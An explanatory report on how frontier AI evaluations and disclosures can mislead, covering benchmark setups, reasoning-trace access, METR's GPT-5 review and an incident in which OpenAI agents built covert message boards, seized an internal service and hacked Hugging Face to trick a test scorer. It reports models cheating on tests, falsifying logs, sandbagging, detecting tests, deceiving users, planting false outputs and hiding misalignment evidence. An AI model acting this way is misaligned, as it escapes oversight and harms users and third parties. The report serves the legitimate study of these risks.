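| Prompts | A small change of wording can change the model's behaviour | In one Apollo Research test, GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of runs when it had a mildly worded goal, and in 20.7% when the prompt called the goal its only measure of success |
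| Tools and software | Poor software around the model can hide an ability | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own software, but less than an hour, on a preliminary estimate, with OpenAI's Codex software |
| Attempts and tokens | A model that runs out of budget looks weaker than it is | OpenAI let GPT-5 write at greater length in its risk tests than API customers could, so outsiders who repeat the tests may get different scores |
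| Grading | A lenient rule can count cheating as skill | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating |
| Safeguards | Safety training can mask what the underlying model would do | Apollo Research found deception in about 4% of GPT-5's runs, but in 28% for a version trained to answer any request |
| Elicitation (how hard testers tried to draw out the ability) | A half-hearted attempt gives a falsely low score | OpenAI calls its GPT-5 results a lower bound, because more prompting or fine-tuning might reveal more |

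Some of these details matter more as models improve. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, for example by exploiting a bug in the test. In November 2025, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating runs as successes would have raised its time horizon by about an hour but would not have changed METR's conclusions.

By June 2026, a model's measured time horizon could depend heavily on how evaluators counted cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and did not consider any of them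 robust. Readers who saw only one figure, without knowing how cheating was counted, could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the model.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists a November 2026 score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on its *Results* page. GPT-6.2 Astra earned that score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

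ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups using an earlier model, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On games it solved under both setups, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many tokens with the adapted one.

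Reasoning effort also affected scores, but mainly on the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% when ARC Prize set the effort to low and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, the model scored at least 96.7% at every level. ARC Prize could have truthfully reported a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9% for the same model.

The setup can also change which model looks best. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72% when the models are compared by the highest scores that ARC Prize lists.

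OpenAI had disputed the official setup when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on it. It objected that the setup discarded the model's reasoning and cut off old parts of the conversation, while ChatGPT keeps the reasoning and summarises conversations that grow too long. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that official scores exclude each company's special settings to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize now labels the setup beside each ARC-AGI-3 result.

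Each side is right about a different question. Researchers need the same setup for every model to compare companies' models fairly, but to study how much harm a model could do, they need the setup that produces its best performance, because a capable attacker would use that one. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of hacking skill, a score of 7.8% would have been falsely reassuring.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing an era of human-level AI based on the 99.9% score. The criticism was easy to make because ARC Prize had published scores from both setups on the day the model came out. When a lab reports a private safety test in a system card, outsiders often have a score from only one setup and can't make this comparison.

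### Scoring the system cards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover most of the details in the table above, as well as whether the developer compared the model with human experts and said what result would have changed its conclusion.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a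 whole reports such evaluations.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in every test. No company gave an example question, a full account of how it drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong.

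A test's answer format can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio's recommended version requires the model to pick every correct answer, and on it o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but readers had no way of knowing that the easier one might not show an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI used the harder version for GPT-5.

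Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest, though the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so a reader can't tell whether the questions ask for facts or for planning. One example, with any dangerous parts removed, would have answered that without spoiling the test.

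The standard measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could score well with a thorough account of a bad test, although outsiders could then see that it was bad. Reed and colleagues also followed the standard's rule that a developer who withholds a sensitive detail for security reasons still gets credit if a third party vouches for that detail. That gives readers some assurance but doesn't let a researcher repeat the test.

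Developers could close many of the gaps with little effort. They could fill some by copying a few facts, such as the number of questions, from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

### Who can read the reasoning traces

Even with a complete description of the setup, a reader may not know why a model got a particular score. The reasoning trace is often the best clue. Anthropic let customers read the raw traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then switched to summaries with Claude 4. Google made the same change for Gemini, and developers complained in a Google forum thread called *Massive Regression* that they could no longer find the flawed assumption behind a wrong answer.

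The table combines the current developer documentation from Anthropic (*Thinking*), Google and OpenAI with published accounts of what evaluators received.

| Company | What customers can read | What contracted evaluators have read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary by a different model, which customers must switch on for recent models | Raw traces (METR) |
| Google | A summary | Raw traces (METR) |
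| OpenAI | No raw reasoning; the API handles it only in opaque or encrypted form | Raw traces (METR), and limited access for Apollo Research |

Most of METR's access came from a pilot study in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided raw reasoning traces from their most capable internal models. Independent researchers can read full traces only from open-weight models, since companies usually hide those of closed models, as the programmer Ronacher observes.

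#### Why the labs hide them

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarizing reasoning traces. One misuse that worries the labs is rivals training their own models on the traces. On newer models, Anthropic hides even the summary by default, mainly so that the answer starts to appear sooner. Several recent Claude models may also refuse when customers try to get around this by asking them to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

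There is also a safety argument for hiding traces. A raw trace can contain crude or dangerous material that the model leaves out of its answer. A lab that showed raw traces to every customer would be tempted to train the model to write more presentable ones, and the model might learn to conceal its intentions in them. This is why METR praised OpenAI for not training against the traces. But the argument is much weaker against showing traces to a few hundred researchers than to millions of customers, because a lab need not train on the researchers' reactions.

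Summaries of reasoning traces are a poor substitute for the full traces in research. If a summary contains no remark that the model might be in a test, the researcher can't tell whether the model never wrote one or the summarising model left it out.

Evaluators who read raw traces may not be free to quote them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before publication. METR does not need approval to publish work that relied only on access that has since become public. OpenAI does not make raw traces public, so findings that depend on them still need its approval after the model's release.

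### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. From this and other evidence, it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, keep itself running outside human control, or mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work. It expected the same of a somewhat better model.

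The time horizon is reassuring only if the model was trying, because a model that deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging) would also get a low score. METR therefore used a monitor based on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to search 789 runs for signs of sandbagging. The monitor found no clear evidence of it, but the automated review caught many cases of cheating.

#### What the traces revealed

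METR's staff read some of the traces and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it recognised the exact task, writing, "The environment is well-known Metr 'Fix Embedding' challenge". In other runs it named the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

Apollo Research, which had rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning, saw much the same. GPT-5 often considered what a typical test looks like or what the grader wanted. It did so less often in runs where it went on to act deceptively, which suggests that it behaves better partly because it thinks it is being tested. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 often deceived even after considering that it might be in a test. The traces also helped to distinguish deception from mistakes. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a run in which the model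 invented a backup refrigerator that the task never mentioned and made up its temperature. A researcher who saw only the false temperature could have taken it for an ordinary error. In other runs, one part of the reasoning justified an action that another part recognised as deceptive.

#### What the checklist added

METR couldn't tell from the traces alone whether training had taught GPT-5 to keep such thoughts out of them, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" much like the one it later used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI published a summary of its answers about GPT-5.

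| What METR needed to assume | OpenAI's answers, in summary | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead evaluators | OpenAI did not artificially suppress the relevant abilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Whether training had that effect indirectly |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | Its abilities fit the trend in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the traces harder to monitor than METR would assume | The compute figures behind the trend |
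| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the scores | Smaller improvements, and anything OpenAI hadn't looked for |

METR seems reasonable to have become more confident after reading these answers. They address the explanation that METR could not test, and OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by lying. But the words "direct" and "drastically" allow for some exceptions.

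METR also acknowledged the evaluation's limits. It had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging and thought a capable enough model could have fooled it. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because the dangers it was looking for arise as soon as a lab uses a model internally.

#### What OpenAI had removed

Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the redactions in METR's full report: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the traces, and context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

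There is no reason to doubt this, but a sceptical outsider would most want to see the first two items. The exact wording would show how carefully OpenAI had qualified its answers. Longer extracts would let other researchers judge whether METR had read the traces correctly and whether the quoted lines were typical. Those researchers can currently criticise METR's method but can't repeat its analysis.

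### How far to trust a trace

A model's trace does not always reveal what led it to its answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a test of this by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and looked at the cases in which a hint had changed the model's choice. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek in 39%. In the rest, the trace contained an argument for the answer but did not mention the hint that had caused it.

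However, a model can follow a hint like that without any reasoning. METR studied clues that were harder to use. When a model had to reason in its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice. Traces may therefore be fairly reliable evidence about complicated plans, such as evading a monitor over many steps, but poor evidence about simple influences, such as a bias towards one group of users. Traces could become less reliable for complicated plans as stronger pre-training lets models do more without writing out their reasoning.

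OpenAI tested how much reasoning traces help monitors detect safety-relevant behaviour, and reported the results in a section added to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026. Across 24 test environments, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. Independent researchers studying a closed model, like the weaker monitors, can't read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 was bad at following instructions about what to write in its trace, which is mildly reassuring because a model that can't control its trace is less able to fake one.

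#### A missing number

Results from traces also need a well-described setup. OpenAI ran a monitor over the reasoning behind a large sample of realistic conversations, and it flagged deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% for o3. On an internal dataset, 81% of the conversations that the monitor flagged were really deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. An outsider might hope to calculate how often GPT-5 deceives its users. If t is the true rate and f is the share of honest responses that the monitor wrongly flags, then

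0.84 × t + f × (1 − t) = 0.021

The value of f depends on what share of the internal dataset was deceptive, which the system card doesn't give. If it was 2%, f is about 0.4% and the true rate is about 2%. If it was 9%, f is about 1.9% and the true rate is about 0.2%. The calculation assumes the monitor works as well on real conversations as on the dataset. Even so, if OpenAI disclosed that share, outsiders could tell whether GPT-5 deceives its users about once in 50 responses or once in 500.

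#### Fewer warnings may not mean a safer model

METR's monitor for sandbagging caught 79% of artificial examples, so it would probably miss some real ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had visible reasoning for only 81 runs and drew no confident conclusions from them. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) object more broadly to relying on traces, saying that "detection is not prevention". This is true, but researchers outside a lab can't directly prevent problems in its models, and detecting them is the most useful thing they can do.

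The hardest case to evaluate is a model that appears to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But in some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot check for this, even with the raw traces, because an evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

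## Records of training runs and internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that powerful AI, unlike a car or a toy, can put the public at risk before it is released. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Tests just before release come too late for these dangers, but METR still wants them because they help prevent misuse by customers.

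Labs also give unreleased models important work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely before it was finished, and that Anthropic estimated it made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. A faulty model doing such work could introduce weaknesses into code or corrupt its successor's training data. The harm would depend on who checked the model's work, which evaluators can't learn by only sending prompts to the finished model. Most outside evaluations have been limited to such prompting, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

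A finished model also reveals little about its training history. If a model cheated halfway through training and later seemed to stop, an evaluator who has only the last checkpoint can't tell whether the rest of training removed the cheating or taught the model to cheat less visibly.

### The missing records

In June 2025 METR published a note on this problem, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* Charnock and colleagues have since proposed specific disclosures about models in internal use. The table lists four kinds of record that would help, with examples based partly on their proposals.

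| Record | What outsiders could learn | What a lab could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared, and whether later training removed it or hid it | Test results from several stages of training, or the checkpoints themselves, as Ai2 does for Olmo |
| Incident logs | How often models break rules, and how quickly staff notice | Counts by type and severity, with the dates of detection and response |
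| Monitoring coverage | Whether a quiet month means that nothing happened or that nobody was looking | The share of internal activity that monitors cover, and how much they catch |
| Use by staff | What a model's mistakes could damage, and how long they could go unnoticed | The kinds of task, how long models run without human steering, and the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |

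An incident log is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity the lab monitors and what share of incidents its monitors catch. Suppose one lab logs 10 incidents in a month. Its monitors cover 20% of internal activity and catch half of the incidents there, so if incidents are equally common elsewhere, the true number is about 10 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 100. A second lab logs 40 incidents, but its monitors cover all activity and catch 80% of incidents, so the true number is about 50, half the first lab's total despite four times as many logged incidents.

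A lab that must publish its incidents could also report fewer by monitoring less. METR acknowledges in its note that disclosure might discourage developers from looking for risks, according to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Publishing the coverage figures alongside the log would make reduced monitoring harder to hide.

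Charnock and colleagues would let labs publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Labs largely choose which details go into SB 53's summaries of internal risk and into the description of a model's uses that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on two OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

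The table compares what was happening at OpenAI with what the public knew. The dates come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal service, and some reached the internet against the rules. One team noticed | Nothing |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the service. An alert led staff to investigate, and they let the test continue | Nothing |
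| 4–7 July | The service failed. Staff discovered the takeover, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed hacking tests | Nothing |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–21 July | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
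| August | OpenAI investigated, with outside help | OpenAI described the earlier message boards at a security conference on 5 August and published its report on 26 August |

If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have heard about the events of May and June.

Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working to place its evaluators inside labs, but OpenAI's dates support the argument. The first signs appeared during training, and a model that a lab doesn't plan to release would normally never reach a pre-release evaluation. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day agents took control of the internal service.

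Better access alone might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's employees saw some of the signs in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Outside experts reading an incident log in June might have pressed OpenAI to stop the tests, or they might have underestimated the problem as its staff did.

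#### What public sources revealed

Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July, including lines of code and other evidence from its systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's 37-page report much less technical than Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI's report contains no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at the conference.

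OpenAI's report also omits the prompt that its researchers gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay within limits or pushed them to succeed by almost any means.

Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did but not why. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers as legitimate. Early reports assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but METR and its partner Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had found a way to produce them within hours of meeting on the message board. A lab that responded only by hiding the answers better would not have addressed the agents' main motive. The investigators learned of this motive from the agents' raw reasoning, which only OpenAI could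 supply.

### What METR's investigators saw

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI had planned for two days and then invited them back twice.

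Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw reasoning. From these, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The research prototype accounted for roughly 95% of the activity.

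The agents tried hard to fool the scorer but rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. They also planted false outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the ones the investigators saw were trial attempts that were easy to notice. In October METR argued that labs should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical. Otherwise, outsiders could get full access to a lab's records and still be misled.

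Three people couldn't read so much material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. A reader on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes METR's account of one failure in this analysis. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the AI analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the AI had played it down on purpose. Still, a second team with the same transcripts and a different company's model could have checked for this kind of bias.

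#### What they could not settle

In a 28 July note, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, METR had described what such an investigation needs. The table compares METR's list of needs, as The Decoder reports it, with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR asked for in July | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research prototype, which OpenAI said it had encrypted and closed to its own researchers as well |
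| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff |
| Automated searches of training data, to see how often similar incidents occurred in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| For a deeper investigation, experiments that remove part of the training data and measure the effect | Outside the agreed scope |

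METR had wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed only to a narrow investigation. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or remedies, the message boards in training, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and did not check its claims.

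The biggest open question is why the agents behaved as they did. At least two explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies.

Training may have taught the agents to set up the July message board. OpenAI writes that they came from a model trained while the earlier board was available. If agents that used the earlier board completed more tasks and earned more reward, training would have strengthened the habit. Forlini quotes OpenAI's statement that unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training", which fits this explanation.

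Alternatively, the test may have caused this behavior. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve as intended, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. If the test was the cause, other capable models might do the same when they face impossible tasks, even if they never used a message board in training.

Both could be true. A researcher could separate them by giving the same impossible tasks to checkpoints from before and after May, or by counting how often runs that used the board earned a reward. OpenAI has published neither result.

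Some readers on LessWrong refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI set its scope, could redact the report and could refuse to invite the investigators back. According to METR's report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Other readers thought the result was much better than OpenAI's account alone. They seem to be right about what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, since the investigators had the original records. The investigation offers much less evidence about whether the incident was unusual at OpenAI, which matters more for judging future risk.

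Public proceedings may reveal more. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a nonprofit legal group sued OpenAI in California in September over the break-in, and that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes far enough, OpenAI might have to hand over internal records, though a court could keep them confidential. At a Senate hearing the day after the suit was filed, METR's president stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

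### The Frontier Risk Report

A few months before the incident, METR had tried to assess the risks of internal use at several companies. Its Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026 and appeared in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces. They also gave it non-public information about the models' capabilities, how each company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could release, and METR then wrote the public report.

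METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026* summarises what it found:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and dealing with opponents.
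- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

The evidence on motive included 44 incidents, according to The Decoder. METR took them from published documents, its own tests and private company reports, so some came from the kind of incident log that outsiders normally can't see. The companies also gave METR facts about architecture, including that their most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This was one reason METR expected monitoring of that reasoning to work.

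METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The events at OpenAI partly confirm that forecast. OpenAI had started the training runs and tests the agents were working in, so they may not fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. But the agents communicated for weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents understood what was happening.

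#### The terms

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a real improvement on earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions in response to their comments. In other ways the terms favoured the companies:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.
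- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR disclosed all this itself and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must share.

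#### How silent withdrawal could bias the report

Suppose six companies join such an assessment and two of them have a serious problem. If all six stay, METR reports the problem at two of six companies. If one of the two leaves after seeing its private report, METR reports the problem at one of five. If both leave, METR can truthfully write that it found the problem at none of the four participants. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that six companies joined.

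Companies with bad results have more reason to leave, so withdrawals would probably make the industry look safer than it is. A careful company could also leave to protect its trade secrets, which would have the opposite effect. METR has not reported any withdrawals, but under these terms it would not have reported one.

One of METR's two main conclusions, that small rogue deployments were plausible at the companies that stayed, would hold whatever was happening elsewhere. The more reassuring conclusion, that agents could not make such a deployment robust, might not apply to a company that had dropped out.

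METR could remove much of the bias by naming the participants at the start, so readers would notice if one dropped out. Some companies might then refuse to join, and METR would lose the access that made the report worthwhile. A less strict option would be to publish only the number of companies that began. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

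## The labs' reasons for withholding, and the replies

Labs usually defend secrecy in a sentence or two, as OpenAI did when it cited competition and safety in the GPT-4 report. Their reasons fit together into an argument with three premises:

1. Publishing technical details would help rivals, thieves and people who want to misuse the models.
2. That harm would outweigh the research that outsiders lose.
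3. Selected outsiders can do the necessary checking in private.

If all three are true, labs should show the technical details only to a few evaluators. But "technical details" covers everything from a model's weights to the number of tokens it could use in a test, so a lab that has justified keeping its weights secret still has to justify withholding the other details.

### Who would benefit from the details

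#### Distillation

The best evidence that rivals would exploit a lab's work comes from distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Researchers regard this as a legitimate technique, but the leading American labs' terms of use forbid rivals from distilling the labs' models.

In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies evaded regional blocks through a grey market of proxies, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and collected reasoning traces as well as answers. The agencies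 call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) supports the general accusation with a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

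Even if the agencies' claims are all true, distillation justifies much less secrecy than the labs practise. A distiller needs a model's outputs and can use them to train a model of a different design. The six companies allegedly distilled the American labs' models while those labs were withholding details of their architectures, data and compute. The risk of distillation is therefore a good reason to hide raw reasoning traces from the general public, but it gives little reason to hide a model's size. The alleged copying does show how much effort rivals will put into reproducing a leading model, so they would certainly read a published training recipe.

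Defences against distillation can also harm research. The agencies advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowance, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. An independent researcher who opens an account and sends thousands of automated prompts looks much like a distiller. If a lab altered its responses, the researcher could publish false results without ever finding out.

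Rivals use what developers publish. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

#### Theft and misuse

Security is a very strong reason to withhold weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without the lab's filters and fine-tune away its refusals. It is a weak reason to withhold most other details. For example, knowing a model's parameter count doesn't help anyone break into the computer that stores it, and a thief who gets the weights will learn the count anyway.

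Some safety information could help an attacker. If a lab published exactly which internal activity its monitors miss, a disloyal employee or a model that had read the document could exploit those gaps. A lab could avoid this by publishing the share of activity its monitors cover without saying where the gaps are.

#### Racing

Secrecy may also give a leading lab time to be careful. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and wants to spend three of those months on safety work before releasing a model. If publishing its methods cuts its lead to two months, finishing the safety work would put it behind.

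Disclosure could also have the opposite effect and reduce risk-taking. A lab that can't see its rivals' methods may assume they are taking risks, and take the same risks to keep up. If every lab could see the others' methods, a dangerous new technique would give nobody a lasting advantage, so labs would have less reason to develop it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether one lab publishes or all of them do, because a lab that publishes alone gives away its lead and learns nothing about its rivals.

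#### Copyright

A list of training sources would help anyone who wanted to sue over them. American developers often rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission and that judges decide case by case. Fortune (2024) describes an essay by Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that ChatGPT's answers could sometimes replace the sites it had learned from. Balaji pointed to falling traffic at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and offered a mathematical way to link a model's output to its training data. Outsiders could test such arguments much more easily with the training data.

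A lawsuit over copied work would harm a lab, but in a different way from the theft of a model. If the copying was unlawful, disclosure would help the people whose work the lab copied, and the public has little reason to treat the lab's loss as an argument against disclosure. If the copying was lawful, the lab would still have to pay to defend itself, so its caution is understandable. In either case, the risk of a lawsuit doesn't explain why a lab withholds compute figures or test conditions.

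#### Which details help most

Nobody has measured how much each kind of information would help a rival. The table gives a rough ranking, based on how much work the information would save.

| Information | What a rival or attacker could do with it | Likely help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards | Very high |
| Full training recipe, including the data mix and reinforcement-learning tasks | Skip a large number of expensive experiments | High |
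| Raw reasoning traces | Train another model on them | High in bulk, low for a small sample |
| Sources of training data | Copy the selection, or sue | Moderate |
| Training compute | Judge how efficient the lab's methods are | Low to moderate |
| Total size, and whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts | Replace a rough outside estimate | Low |
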